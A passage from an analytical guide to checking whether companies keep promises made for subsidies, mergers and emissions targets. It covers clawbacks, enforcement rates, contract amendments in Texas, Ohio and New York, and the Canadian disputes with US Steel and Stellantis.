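Those figures do not prove that Legere's forecast was wrong, because he compared the merged company with what T-Mobile and Sprint would have employed if they had stayed separate, which nobody can observe. If T-Mobile hired nobody to replace the lost staff, it ended up about 14,000 below its starting point. It would then have 11,000 more employees than the separate companies only if those companies would have cut about 25,000 people, nearly a third of their combined workforce. That is hard to believe, but no auditor could have ruled it out, because auditors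 can only verify a promise measured from a starting level they can look up.

T-Mobile kept the promises that regulators measured and broke the one they did not, but measurement may not be the reason. Comparing these promises holds the company, the managers and the merger constant, yet the promises also differed in how much they cost to keep. T-Mobile needed a good network to win customers, and it told the FCC in a letter that the targets matched its existing plans. It went well past its mid-band target, which suggests that it would have built much of that network anyway. The jobs promise was probably more expensive to keep, because mergers usually save money partly by eliminating duplicated jobs.

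Low-band coverage is a better test because the last homes to be covered are usually the most remote and least profitable. T-Mobile's low-band coverage rose from about 98% to 98.45% in over a year, still slightly short of 99%. If it reaches 99%, the measurement and the threat of having to pay probably helped.

California offers a fairer comparison because it attached a target of 1,000 new jobs to its own approval and appointed an independent monitor to track the conditions. The California Public Utilities Commission lists both on its page about the merger but doesn't report there whether T-Mobile met the target, so readers have to look for the answer in the monitor's reports.

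### Questions to ask about the checker

A checker's powers are more informative than its name. An analyst should ask whether the checker can choose its own sample or sees only what the company sends, and whether it can inspect places for which the company has no evidence, such as homes with no customers. The checker should also be able to return after the deadline, in case the company has since cut staff.

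A checker's independence depends on who chooses it, pays it and can dismiss it. A firm selected by the company may be honest but still hope for more work from the same client. An agency checking its own deals has a similar problem, since a failure would embarrass its officials. A legislature's auditor is usually a safer choice if it has access to the company's records.

The checker also has to know how to measure what the company promised. An accountant can count employees but will struggle to judge whether a factory is the kind the company promised or whether a network reaches 99% of the population. This expertise doesn't have to be expensive, though. A university team used public websites to test over 400,000 addresses, and a state regulator could have done the same.

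Finally, an analyst should ask whom the checker must report to, by what date, and whether it must publish a bad result. The Connect America Fund's administrator published a figure for companies' shortfalls but gave little detail about where the shortfalls were or whether the affected homes had slow service or none, so the figure is of little use to a county checking on its own provider. If nobody outside the company has seen the evidence, the analyst should record the promise as "reported kept" and leave it out of any count of promises known to have been kept.

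## Working out what a broken promise costs the company

When a check shows that a company has fallen short of its promise, the company's likely loss depends on the remedies in its contract and on how often officials use them. Many contracts contain remedies that officials rarely use, so an analyst should look into both.

### Five remedies

A full clawback requires a company that misses its target to repay the entire subsidy. Under a prorated one, a company that falls 10% short returns 10% of the subsidy, as Good Jobs First's *Key Reforms* explains. Some governments combine the two and demand the whole sum, with interest, if the company shuts down or leaves the state. In each case, the government has to recover money the company may already have spent.

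Reducing later payments avoids that problem. If a state owes a company $1 million a year for 200 jobs and the company has only 150, the state can send $750,000. Cancellation ends all future payments but lets the company keep what it has already received, so a threat that is serious in the first year of a ten-year deal has no force after the last payment.

An added penalty is a charge on top of any repayment, or a charge on a company that never received money. T-Mobile would owe one if it missed its 2026 network targets. Ledebur and Woodward (1990), in *Adding a Stick to the Carrot*, treated penalties as separate from clawbacks. The distinction matters because returning a subsidy without interest is a mild punishment. A company that repays $10 million after five years has had an interest-free loan, which saved it about $3.4 million if it would otherwise have borrowed at 6%.

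Payment after performance means the company receives support only once it has met its targets, so the government has no money to recover if the company fails. But the company has to finance the project in the meantime, which is difficult for small companies and unattractive to large ones. Foxconn's negotiator, for example, wanted $200 million up front. A government that insists on paying afterward may have to offer more, or may lose the project to another government that pays sooner.

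| Remedy | What the government risks | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Full clawback | Money it cannot collect, and the cost of trying | All of its support, even after years of partial performance |
| Prorated clawback | The same | A share of its support that matches the shortfall |
| Reduction of later payments | Earlier payments for jobs that then disappear | Part of its future support |
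| Cancellation | Everything it has paid so far | All of its future support |
| Added penalty | A penalty it cannot collect | More than it received |
| Payment after performance | Roads, land and other help it provided early | Its own spending, if it falls short or the government changes its mind |

### What American states could do in 2012

Mattera and colleagues also counted the remedies in their 238 state programmes. These counts, like their figures on checking, date from 2012 and are useful only as history.

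| Remedy in the programme's rules | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Mandatory penalty with no exceptions | 94 |
| Penalty weakened by discretion or exceptions | 84 |
| Payment after performance | 41 |
| Little or no recourse | 19 |

The first two rows together cover the 178 programmes that had a penalty, whether a clawback, a reduction or a cancellation. Of the 84 programmes with weaker penalties, 53 let officials choose whether to apply them, and 31 had mandatory penalties with exceptions. Across the programmes, the exceptions included "unforeseen business circumstances", economic downturns and, in nine cases, a good-faith effort by the company. Such exceptions excuse companies when they are most likely to miss their targets.

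One deal can also combine several subsidies with different rules. In 2004, North Carolina officials put together a package worth up to about $280 million for a Dell computer plant in Winston-Salem. In October 2009, Dell said it would close the plant and lay off 900 workers. Governor Bev Perdue promised to recover "every red cent". Local governments got back about $26 million and the state recovered a $1.5 million grant, but Dell would not give up roughly $6 million in state tax credits.

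### What Ohio did about broken promises

A contract's wording shows only what officials may do, but the Ohio Auditor of State has also reported how often the state took action. The table covers companies that received tax credits and missed their job or payroll commitments, grouped by the year their agreements closed out.

| Closeout year | Companies that fell short | No action | State took action |
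|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 15 | 52% |
| 2022 | 33 | 16 | 52% |
| 2023 | 28 | 8 | 71% |
| All three | 92 | 39 | 58% |

Ohio was much more lenient about loans. It acted in only one of the 16 cases in which a borrower fell short, one of eight in 2022 and none of eight in 2023. It also took no action against four borrowers from 2021 that had missed their commitments or could not document their projects.

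For tax credits, the chance of enforcement was about 58%. The chance of having to repay was probably lower, since "action" could also mean something milder, such as a shorter tax credit. But some of these companies may have missed by only a few jobs, and Ohio's development agency has long been forgiving about near misses, so a company that falls far short may face a higher chance of action than 58%. The improvement in 2023 is encouraging, but with so few companies it could be luck.

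### Calculating the expected cost

These rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier example of the manufacturer that took $10 million, promised 400 jobs and hired 250. Hiring the other 150 people would cost the company a net $6 million, while leaving the jobs unfilled would cost it $3 million in reputation and future subsidies, plus whatever the state makes it pay. With an auditor, the state has a 90% chance of detecting the shortfall. If it then enforces a full clawback as often as Ohio acted on its tax credits, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.58 × $10 million, or about $5.2 million.

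| Terms of the $10 million | Amount at stake | Chance of enforcement | Expected penalty | Total expected loss | Hires the other 150? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full clawback, enforced like Ohio's tax credits | $10 million | 58% | $5.2 million | $8.2 million | Yes |
| Prorated clawback, enforced like Ohio's tax credits | $3.75 million | 58% | $2.0 million | $5.0 million | No |
| Full clawback, enforced like Ohio's loans | $10 million | 1 in 16 | $0.6 million | $3.6 million | No |
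| Payment after performance, at $25,000 a job | $3.75 million | 100% | $3.4 million | $6.4 million | Yes |

The prorated clawback and the payment after performance put the same $3.75 million at stake, but they lead to opposite decisions. When the state pays after performance, it only has to refuse to pay for jobs that don't exist, and the 10% chance of escape is the chance that it misses an inflated claim. To get the same result from the prorated clawback, the state would have to act against about 89% of the companies it caught.

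An analyst can estimate the expected penalty in a real deal from the support the company has received so far, the share it would have to repay, and the agency's record of pursuing similar companies. The cost of keeping the promise is harder to find out, but a rough comparison may be enough. For example, a clawback with an expected penalty of $2 million will not stop a company from abandoning a $500 million factory.

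### Why governments hold back

The manufacturer in the example still employs 250 people. If the state demands $10 million, the company may close the plant, and voters may blame the official who sent the demand. That official may have announced the deal, and would then have to admit in public that it had failed.

Officials also worry that enforcement will deter other companies and harm the state's "business climate". Greg LeRoy, the founder of Good Jobs First, argues in the report by Mattera and colleagues that there is no evidence of this. He lists large recoveries, including $24.7 million that New York City took back from Pfizer in 2010 and $13 million that Philips Semiconductor repaid to Albuquerque in 2002. But LeRoy campaigns for clawbacks, and nobody can count the companies that went elsewhere without saying so. The harm is probably small, though, because a company that expects to meet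 its targets has little reason to fear a clear rule.

Sometimes the government can't recover much. If a company goes bankrupt, the government becomes one of several creditors, and seven of the programmes in the 2012 count excused bankrupt companies altogether. When Evergreen Solar announced in 2011 that it would shut a subsidised factory in Massachusetts, the state expected to get back only $3 million of the $21 million it had paid in grants. A state owed $50,000 by a small firm could also easily spend more than that on lawyers.

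Companies can also reasonably complain that it is unfair for a government to reclaim an entire award when they stop performing near the end of a long agreement. A legal note on Mondaq cites two disputes, Owens-Brockway and VWS, as examples of this risk. If a company employs 300 people for nine years of a ten-year deal and then closes, the town has had nine years of wages and taxes, but a full clawback would treat the company as harshly as one that took the money and never opened. The note advises companies to negotiate these terms before signing and, if they later face a full clawback, to consider seeking compensation for the jobs and investment they did provide.

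The government can reply that the company agreed to ten years and priced its bid accordingly. A full clawback also gives the company a strong reason to stay for the tenth year. But once the company has decided to leave, it gains nothing by leaving gradually, since it owes the same amount whether it lays off 50 people or all 300. A clause that reduces the debt for each completed year seems fairer, and officials may be more willing to enforce it.

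Some of Ohio's inaction may therefore have been sensible. But the state's reasons hardly matter for a forecast, because a company that expects leniency has less reason to keep its promises either way.

### Canada and US Steel

Governments sometimes pursue large companies that break their promises. In 2007 US Steel bought the Canadian steelmaker Stelco for about US$1.1 billion. The deal needed federal approval under the Investment Canada Act, which lets the government review foreign takeovers. To get approval, US Steel promised, among other things, to raise production in Canada by 10% over three years and employ an average of 3,105 people there.

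Demand for steel collapsed in 2008, and US Steel shut down most of its Canadian production. In July 2009 the government asked the Federal Court to order the company to keep its promises and fine it C$10,000 a day for each of the two it had broken. No Canadian government had taken a foreign investor to court over such promises before. US Steel blamed the recession, which had hurt every steelmaker, and argued that the law's penalties were unconstitutional. It lost that argument in two courts, and in 2011 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

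The two sides settled in December 2011, before any court had decided whether the recession was a good excuse. US Steel agreed to keep making steel in Canada until 2015, invest another C$50 million in its plants and give C$3 million to local communities. In 2013 it announced that it would permanently stop making steel at its Hamilton plant, and in 2014 its Canadian subsidiary sought protection from its creditors.

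The fines would have come to C$7.3 million a year, which is very little for a company deciding whether to run steel mills without enough orders. The threat of a court order probably worried US Steel more. By persisting, the government got a settlement worth more than three years of fines, at least on paper, but not the production and jobs that US Steel had promised.

### Canada and Stellantis

Canada is currently in dispute with the carmaker Stellantis. In May 2022 the federal government pledged up to C$529 million, and Ontario up to C$513 million, towards a C$3.6 billion plan to convert plants in Brampton and Windsor to build electric vehicles, according to a briefing by the industry department, ISED (2025). The Brampton plant stopped production for the conversion and was due to start building the Jeep Compass in 2026. In October 2025 Stellantis said it would build the Compass in Illinois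 instead.

By then Canada had paid about C$222 million, according to the Privy Council Office's *Question Period Note* (2025). It paid only for costs that Stellantis had already incurred, so the company qualified for payment by spending money on the plants, not by building cars or employing people in them. An analyst who hears that a government "pays only on results" should therefore check which results trigger payment.

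The contract sets out a slow process. The department first tries to resolve the problem with the company, then issues a notice of breach and gives it a chance to put things right. The minister can declare a default and try to recover the money only if the company still doesn't comply. In November 2025 Canada started this process and paused all further payments. By early December the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, said Stellantis was in default (Bloomberg Law's *Stellantis Gets Canada Default Notice After Jeep Moved to US* (2025)).

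Jeff Hines, the president of Stellantis's Canadian business, told MPs that American tariffs had made investment decisions "extremely difficult" and that nobody had expected such turmoil when the company signed its contracts. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2025), he says that the company was adding about 1,500 jobs in Windsor and had created 600 engineering jobs since 2022. He also said that Brampton was "not closed", but would not say whether the contracts guaranteed a specific number of jobs. Mopar Insiders reported that another representative, Teresa Piruzza, denied any breach and told MPs that the plant was on "an operational pause". The contract includes a commitment about closing facilities, so describing the plant as paused rather than closed may have helped the company legally.

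That argument became harder to make in 2026. In September Stellantis said it saw "no long-term business case" for Brampton (Claims Journal, *Canada Says Stellantis Owes Hundreds of Millions, Mulls Lawsuit*, 2026). On November 9 it announced it would sell the plant to Roshel, a Canadian maker of armoured vehicles. Joly responded with another default notice and gave the company 30 days to fix the problem or face a lawsuit (AP, *Canada threatens to sue Stellantis over auto plant sale*, 2026).

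Stellantis has offered to return C$24 million, which it says is what it received for Brampton, while Joly says the company owes "hundreds of millions" (Anderson (2026), in *Canada Says Stellantis Owes It Hundreds Of Millions Of Dollars*). The offer is about 11% of what Canada has paid for the two plants. If most of the money went to Windsor, where Stellantis is hiring, the offer is similar to a prorated clawback, and Canada is asking for something closer to a full clawback.

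Outsiders cannot tell which figure the contract supports. The department at first withheld the specific remedies for default and the split between the plants, even from MPs. MPs received the full contract in December 2025, on condition that they discuss it in private, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates' *Evidence* (2025). Officials argue that publishing repayment terms would weaken their position in future negotiations and make companies less willing to share information. That may be true, but secrecy also prevents the public from judging whether the government is enforcing its rights.

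Two days after announcing the notice, Joly said Stellantis could be eligible for more public money if it kept the plant (Van Dyk, 2026, *Joly says Stellantis could get more government money*). The government made this offer while threatening to sue because it wants jobs in Brampton more than it wants a refund. Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, called a later meeting with the company "challenging" but "productive" (Global News, *Stellantis meeting ‘challenging’ but ‘productive’, Premier Ford says*).

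On November 24 Stellantis sued the union Unifor, accusing it of blocking the access to the plant that the company needs for an environmental assessment before the sale (Ha (2026), in *Stellantis suing Unifor, accuses union of blocking access to Brampton plant*). Stellantis expects to complete the sale by the end of the year, and the 30 days end in mid-December. Thirteen months after Joly first threatened legal action, Canada had stopped its payments and issued two default notices, but it had not sued.

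Even recovering the full C$222 million might not have kept the Compass in Brampton. That is about US$155 million, roughly 1% of the US$13 billion that Stellantis plans to invest in the United States over four years. A clawback can recover no more than the government has paid, plus interest, so it has little influence when tariffs put much larger sums at stake.

Canada handled a similar failure at Ford much more quietly. Ford had agreed to convert its Oakville plant to electric vehicle production with C$295 million of federal support, then changed its plans. The two sides ended the agreement by mutual consent in March 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*. Counting only default notices would miss this case, just as counting only clawbacks would miss companies that renegotiated to avoid them.

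A large employer that breaks its promise should therefore expect years of argument and a partial settlement. But two cases from one country are weak evidence. Both are well known because the government fought, and in many other cases it may never have done so.

### Whether penalties make companies perform

A penalty can protect public money without creating jobs. Wisconsin paid Foxconn nothing under the first contract, but Foxconn did not build the promised factory. To find out whether remedies also change what companies do, researchers need to know what the same companies would have done without them.

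Between 2014 and 2021, California allocated more than $1.5 billion through its main business subsidy, the California Competes Tax Credit. Each company signs a five-year contract with yearly milestones for jobs, pay and investment. Tesla, for example, committed to growing from about 6,500 employees to about 11,000 and investing about $2.4 billion. A company that misses a milestone cannot claim that year's credit until it catches up. The state can also take back credits if the company doesn't maintain the jobs for three years after the contract ends.

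Hyman, Freedman and colleagues (2022), in *Firm Responses to State Hiring Subsidies*, studied the programme using the way California ranks applicants. Each one gets a score:

score = tax credit requested ÷ (promised payroll + promised investment)

California advances the companies with the lowest scores until their requests add up to twice the available budget, and officials then choose among them. Some others, such as companies that certify they would otherwise leave the state, advance regardless of their score. The cutoff depends on who else applies, so no company can aim for it precisely. Companies just below the cutoff should therefore be much like those just above it, except that the ones below have a better chance of receiving a credit.

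Among about 1,600 larger applicants, those that met the cutoff increased their California employment and payroll by over 25% within three years, compared with those that did not. The researchers found little sign that the companies had cut jobs in other states to do so. Comparing applicants that did and did not meet the cutoff gives much stronger evidence than simply comparing subsidised and unsubsidised companies.

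Many promises still failed. The researchers estimate that the state recaptured 37% of the credits it offered, although the most common result for a company was no recapture. Some companies gave up their credits voluntarily because they did not expect to meet their goals. The scoring may be partly to blame, since a company can improve its chances by promising more jobs than it is likely to create, and without the milestones it would face no penalty for doing so.

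California's officials had learned from Texas, whose Enterprise Fund paid cash grants and had trouble recovering them. Governments usually hand over cash before the company invests, whereas yearly milestones protect California's money well by letting the state stop a credit as soon as a company falls behind. But the study cannot separate the effects of the milestones on hiring from those of the credit itself and of officials choosing companies that needed help, because every winner faced the same remedies and the losers got neither the credit nor the penalties.

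To test clawbacks directly, a government would have to give similar companies the same support and attach a clawback to only some of the deals. Governments have had little reason to do this. Comparing existing contracts is a poor substitute, since the riskiest projects may get the harshest terms. Remedies probably improve performance somewhat, especially when they are automatic and the company is close to its target, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

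A forecaster should not count remedies twice. Most of the deals behind the Virginia, Ohio and North Carolina base rates already allowed the state to withhold or reclaim money, so a standard clawback should not raise the estimate. If the state pays after the company meets yearly milestones, and the comparison group lacked this arrangement, the forecaster might add about five percentage points. If the contract has no remedy, or the agency never uses the one it has, the estimate should fall by at least as much.

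Some agencies publish their record of recovering money from companies that broke their promises. The North Carolina Department of Commerce, for instance, releases a *Clawback Report* every April and October. Where there is no such report, a journalist can ask the agency how many of the last ten companies that missed their targets had to pay anything back.

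## Checking whether the promise has been changed since

If officials lower a company's target in time, the company is never listed as having missed it. They can do this through an amendment, a change to the agreed terms that the two sides make after announcing the deal. An amendment can turn a broken promise into a kept one without the company hiring anybody, as Wisconsin's rewritten contract did for Foxconn.

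The Texas Enterprise Fund pays cash grants to companies choosing between Texas and another state. In 2004 it gave $3.6 million to the Texas Energy Center, which agreed to create 1,500 jobs at other companies. The centre also had to have 100 jobs at its own site by the end of August 2005 and meet a $20 million investment requirement. An amendment that took effect in December 2005, three months after the deadline, removed both requirements and gave the centre extra job credits for high salaries. *An Audit Report on The Texas Enterprise Fund* (2014), by the Texas State Auditor's Office, lists the grant among the completed projects, as one that finished early because of "surplus jobs".

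Another Texas company, Albany Engineered Composites, promised 337 jobs by 2014, including 55 by the end of 2008. It created 17 in that first year. An amendment effective December 30, 2009 cut the total to 137 jobs and the grant from $1 million to $300,000. The state's next check covered the period ending one day later, when the new schedule required no jobs and the company had created none. The two sides may not have agreed to the change by then. *Recession Pounds Perry's Jobs Fund*, a January 2010 report by the watchdog group Texans for Public Justice, still listed the target as 337, and NBC DFW later reported that Governor Rick Perry's office had rewritten the contract since that month. The state auditors complained that the office did not always put signature dates on its amendments.

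Easing the terms for a few projects can noticeably improve a programme's record. Texans for Public Justice reviewed 45 Texas projects and found that 12 had missed their job commitments, a success rate of 73%. The governor's office had eased the terms of eight others. If all eight would otherwise have failed, the success rate under the original terms was 56%. The true figure is probably between 56% and 73%. An analyst who uses an official compliance rate therefore needs to know whether it is based on the original or the revised targets.

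### What Texas changed

Nathan Jensen and Calvin Thrall came across the Texas amendments while studying something else. In November 2017 they asked the state for the applications and contracts for all 164 of the fund's grants. The state had amended 56 of the contracts, or 34%, and the researchers obtained 48 of those. They also counted 61 firms that paid clawbacks or made similar repayments. Texas lists clawbacks on a public website, but it did not publish the amendments.

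Some amendments are harmless, so the 34% is not a failure rate. Jensen and Thrall sorted the changes into four types: technical changes, later deadlines, lower targets and wider definitions of a job. A single contract could include several of these.

Technical changes were the least common. A food manufacturer, for example, amended its contract because it had changed its name to Cerealto. But technical changes can cover more than paperwork. Dow Chemical's technical amendments lowered the number of existing jobs it had to maintain, because it was transferring jobs to another company, more of them than it had promised to create.

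Extending a promise's deadline doesn't change its headline number. Continental Automotive's 2013 amendment delayed each of its yearly job targets by two years, moving the final deadline from December 2016 to December 2018.

In 2008 the state cut Lockheed Martin's requirement from 800 jobs to 550 (31%) and its grant from $5.48 million to $4 million (27%). The governor's office kept reporting that the company had created 800 jobs, according to Mother Jones (2011).

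The most common change, and the hardest to notice, was a wider definition of a job. The bank Comerica received $3.5 million in 2007 to move its headquarters to Dallas and create 200 jobs. Five years later, an amendment kept the target at 200 but let the bank count staff at two subsidiaries, along with 15 executives, including the chief executive, if they moved to Dallas or Houston. The contract also set a minimum average wage, and Jensen said in Governing's *Corporate Tax Deals May Be Public* that adding 15 executives was "a great way to ensure" the bank met it.

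### Which companies fought to keep their records private

Texas law lets companies object when somebody requests their records, and a state supreme court ruling lets them withhold information that would help competitors. Companies objected to 45 of Jensen and Thrall's 164 requests, or 27%. The researchers then tested which companies were most likely to object.

Firms with amended contracts were 15 to 24 percent more likely to object than other firms, while firms that had already paid clawbacks were 12 to 15 percent less likely. These figures are differences in probability, so they are best read as percentage points. A gap of 20 points would mean that about 41% of the firms with amended contracts objected, compared with 21% of the rest.

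Jensen and Thrall had not expected the result for clawbacks. In their 2021 summary for ProMarket, they suggest that the public can already see that companies that paid clawbacks failed, while a company that quietly amended its agreement still has a reputation to protect. They cite evidence that bad press lowers a company's value. They use the term "bait-and-switch" for publicly promising jobs and then privately withdrawing part of the promise.

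The amendments were less secret than Jensen and Thrall believed when they wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had made the changes public. Whittaker (2010), in *Enterprise Fund Carrying Too Many Ones?*, reported Perry's announcement that he would amend 11 contracts. A 2013 bill summarised by LegiPlex (2013) ordered the state auditor to describe the grants whose job goals officials had reduced, and the resulting audit gave the old and new terms for several companies. Lockheed Martin objected to the records request six years after Mother Jones had reported its lower target, so it can hardly have been trying to keep that number out of the press.

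Objections also varied by type of amendment. Among the contracts the researchers could read, only two of the 11 firms that had lowered their targets objected, and only one of the 13 that had changed their schedules, both below the overall rate of 27%. Seven of the firms that had widened the definition of a job objected. Jensen and Thrall note that most of the firms with lower targets or later deadlines had also paid clawbacks, so their failures were already public. That fits their theory, but the numbers are tiny, and some of the companies that fought hardest are missing because they blocked release.

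Companies may also have had ordinary commercial reasons to object. A competitor could use a file that explains why an expansion stalled. Some objections were too broad to reveal much about motive. Apple's law firm, for example, challenged almost everything in Apple's application, including information already public.

Jensen and Thrall call their study exploratory. It covers one programme, they had no clear theory before collecting the data, and some of the results lost statistical significance when they controlled for other features of the firms and deals. An objection is therefore a reason to ask about amendments, but it is weak evidence that a company's contract was amended. Given the 20-point gap above, about half of the firms that objected would have had amended contracts, compared with 28% of the firms that did not object. The finding that Texas often eased its terms is much firmer,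 because it comes from the contracts themselves.

### Complaints in Ohio and New York

In February 2020 the Ohio Attorney General, Dave Yost, told legislators that changing an agreement after signing it was like "moving the goal posts". He argued that if the lower targets had been enough to justify the deal, the state would presumably have adopted them at the start. He wanted an independent authority to review such changes before they took effect.

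His office's report gives only modest evidence of the problem. Five companies with tax credits had asked before their final check to lower their commitments in exchange for smaller credits. The changes saved the state $25,907 in total, or about $5,200 per company. Of the 81 companies with tax credits, 44 (54%) complied. If all five were among those 44 and would have failed under their original terms, the rate would have been 48%. The report also describes three road grants whose amendments removed required commitments. All three counted as compliant once the recipients finished the roads.

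Ohio's development agency replied that companies had delivered 26,486 jobs against 25,812 promised, or 102.6%. That result is less impressive if 25,812 is the total after the amendments rather than the number companies first promised.

New York lowered some companies' job targets after they had missed them. The New York State Comptroller examined 25 companies in the Excelsior Jobs Program, which gives tax credits over ten years to companies that create jobs or invest. In four of the 39 cases where the state had authorised credits for these companies, officials had reduced the year's job requirement to the number of jobs the company had created. The three companies involved received $358,329 more than they would have under their original agreements.

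One company's target for 2012 fell from 600 to 363 "for no apparent reason", and officials could not show that the company had justified the change. If officials set a requirement by looking at the result, the company cannot miss it, so meeting it doesn't show whether the company kept its original promise.

Another of the three was the dairy Muller Quaker, which had promised 186 full-time jobs for 2013. It needed at least 140 to claim any of its credit, according to Westfair Online, until the state lowered the dairy's target. The agency's spokesman said the auditors had not found "a single instance" of the state providing incentives improperly.

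The Muller Quaker dairy did not keep its promise, but New York may still have got reasonable value for its money. The Citizens Budget Commission calculates that the dairy invested about $200 million and employed an average of 143 people for two and a half years before it closed, and that the state paid about $2,000 per job per year.

### When a lower target is reasonable

If an unforeseen recession hits during a ten-year deal and the state insists on the original job target, the company may give up on the project, and the town loses even the jobs that were still possible. A spokeswoman for Perry defended the Texas amendments on these grounds, telling The Texas Tribune (*When Firms Missed Job Goals, Perry Repeatedly Relaxed Rules*, 2014) that restructured contracts let companies keep creating jobs after "an unexpected obstacle".

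Her best example is the chemical company Huntsman, which received $2.75 million in 2005 and promised 326 jobs. After the recession, the state lowered the target to 285, extended the deadline and reduced the penalty for missing it. Huntsman eventually created more than 400 jobs. It might have done so without the amendment, but cancelling the grant in 2010 would have looked like a mistake in hindsight.

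Texas amended its contract with the aerospace company Rockwell Collins twice within about a year, and the company created no jobs. The governor's office recorded a repayment of $616,949, while the company said it had repaid everything it received.

Supporters of renegotiation also argue that the public pays less when the company promises less. The Texas contracts bear this out only partly.

| Company | Jobs required | Grant | Grant per job |
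|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 800, then 550 | $5.48 million, then $4 million | $6,850, then $7,273 |
| Huntsman | 326, then 285 | $2.75 million, unchanged | $8,436, then $9,649 |
| Rockwell Collins | 334, then 105 | $1.68 million, then $0.84 million | $5,025, then $7,992 |
| KLN Steel Products | 300, then 156 | $900,000, then $450,000 | $3,000, then $2,885 |
| Albany | 337, then 137 | $1 million, then $300,000 | $2,967, then $2,190 |

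Texas cut four of the five grants, but in three of the five deals it ended up offering more money per job. KLN and Albany accepted less per job and still finished with none. (Both come from the auditors' list of terminated and inactive projects, so they don't show how often amended deals fail.)

The size of the cut also affects whether companies try to keep their original promises. In the earlier example, the manufacturer hired its last 150 people at a cost of $6 million because breaking its promise under a full clawback would have cost about $8.2 million, including an expected penalty of $5.2 million.

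Suppose the company thinks it has a 50% chance of persuading the state to lower the target from 400 jobs to the 250 it already has and let it keep the whole $10 million grant. The expected penalty halves to $2.6 million, the total falls to $5.6 million, and the company no longer hires. If the state would lower the target only in exchange for a proportionate $3.75 million of the grant, the total is about $7.5 million, and the company hires. A government can therefore agree to lower a target without removing the company's reason to perform, provided that the company must give up part of the grant in return.

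### Telling a fair adjustment from a hidden failure

The timing of a change is usually the easiest thing to check. A company that asks for new terms a year before its deadline is at least admitting the problem early. Martifer, which made parts for wind turbines, got its first extension on the day its first compliance report was due. That extension delayed only ten jobs, until April 2009. By the end of 2012, after a second extension, the company had 48 of the 184 jobs then required.

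Texas's rule was to amend contracts only for companies that had met their targets so far or paid the penalty for missing them. This was sensible because it stops a company from using an amendment to erase a past failure. But the Texas State Auditor's Office found that officials had not adequately checked whether companies met these conditions before four of the 31 amendments that required the check.

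The company should also be able to show what changed and why it could not reasonably have planned for it. A recession that hit the whole industry is a better reason than a product that didn't sell. The new terms should fit the reason, so a six-month delay in construction might justify a six-month extension but not halving the target.

A fair amendment also reduces the support at least in proportion to the cut in the promise, and still requires the company to do more than it already does. If the new target equals the present headcount, the company can comply without adding any jobs. A wider definition of which jobs count is especially suspect, because it can include people who already worked for the company. The analyst should recount the jobs using the old definition.

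Who approves the change also matters. In Texas, the governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House all had to approve a grant, but the governor's office could amend it alone. From September 2011, the office had to give the other two officials 14 days' notice of an amendment. Auditors tested 15 later amendments and found that the office could not document that it had given this notice for three of them. They suggested that legislators consider requiring the other two officials to approve amendments as well.

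Michigan makes its incentive contracts public and summarises the amendments in an annual report, so residents can compare what a company first promised with what it promises now. If an agency publishes only the current target, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that meets it has kept its original promise.

Even an amendment that passes all of these tests should sharply lower the estimated chance that the company will keep its original promise, because companies rarely ask for a lower target when they expect to reach the higher one. But Huntsman shows that the estimate should not fall to zero.

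### Scoring the first and current terms

Checking for changes starts on the day of the announcement, when an analyst should save dated copies of every document that sets out the promise, because agencies and companies can replace what is on their websites.

Each year, the analyst should ask the agency for every amendment, with the date each side signed it and the date it took effect. Asking about individual contracts is also worthwhile, because the agency's list may be incomplete. Jensen and Thrall found discrepancies between the Texas governor's list and the contracts, possibly because the list left out changes made before a project began, such as SpaceX's.

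The next step is to compare the versions line by line, including the definitions and yearly milestones. This also works for documents a company can rewrite without anyone's consent, such as an AI company's safety framework.

The analyst can then score the company twice, as in these four cases.

| Company | Against the first terms | Against the current terms |
|---|---|---|
| Huntsman | Enough jobs, but late | Job target exceeded |
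| Muller Quaker, 2013 | Missed | Met |
| Albany, end of 2009 | Missed | Met, with no jobs yet due |
| Rockwell Collins | Missed | Missed |

Both scores should count only milestones that have fallen due. In a dispute reported by CBS News, Texans for Public Justice claimed that the Texas fund had delivered barely a third of its promised jobs by the end of 2010. Perry's office objected that the group had counted targets for later years. The analyst should record a company that is on schedule in year three of ten as "not yet due" rather than as a failure.

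Forecasts also need separate figures for the original target and the amended one. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of meeting its original target and, if it misses, a 25% chance that the state will have lowered the target enough for it to pass. The chance of official compliance is then 40% + 0.25 × 60%, or 55%. A bank that wants to know whether the company will have to repay its grant needs the 55% figure, while a town planning a school for the workers' children needs the 40% figure.

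## Weighing public attention and reputation

A company can lower its target quietly only if nobody remembers the original one. An analyst should therefore estimate public attention both when the company announces the promise and when the deadline arrives. The company benefits from attention when it makes the promise, but can be hurt by attention at the deadline if it has broken it.

The second kind can decide a close case. In the earlier example, the manufacturer facing an auditor hired its last 150 people because breaking its promise would have cost $600,000 more than keeping it. The cost of breaking it included $1 million for bad press, so the company would not have hired them if it had expected nobody to report the failure.

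### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

The best evidence on the two kinds of attention comes from companies' promises to cut greenhouse gases. Most of these promises were not contractually binding, so a company that broke one risked little except its reputation.

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu studied 1,041 firms with emissions targets ending in 2020, using companies' own climate reports collected by the organisation CDP. The targets ran for more than three years and covered most of a firm's emissions from its operations or from the energy it bought.

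A firm "achieved" its target if it reported reaching it, and "failed" if its 2021 report still showed it short. It "disappeared" if it last reported on the target before 2021 and was still short then. For example, a firm might set a target in 2016, report progress for two years and then never mention it again. The researchers left out firms that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether.

By these definitions, 633 firms achieved their targets, 88 failed and 320 disappeared. The failure rate depends heavily on how an analyst treats the 320.

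| Treatment of the 320 disappeared firms | Failures | Firms counted | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count none as failures | 88 | 1,041 | 8.5% |
| Leave them out | 88 | 721 | 12.2% |
| Count 63.2% as failures | 290 | 1,041 | 27.9% |
| Count all as failures | 408 | 1,041 | 39.2% |

The researchers looked at disappeared firms that had promised to cut their total emissions, rather than emissions per unit of output. They compared those firms' targets with the emissions they later disclosed, and found that 63.2% would have missed. Applying that share to all 320 is an assumption, but the resulting 28% is probably the fairest of the four rates. Some of the other firms had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one for a later year. The pandemic explains little, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

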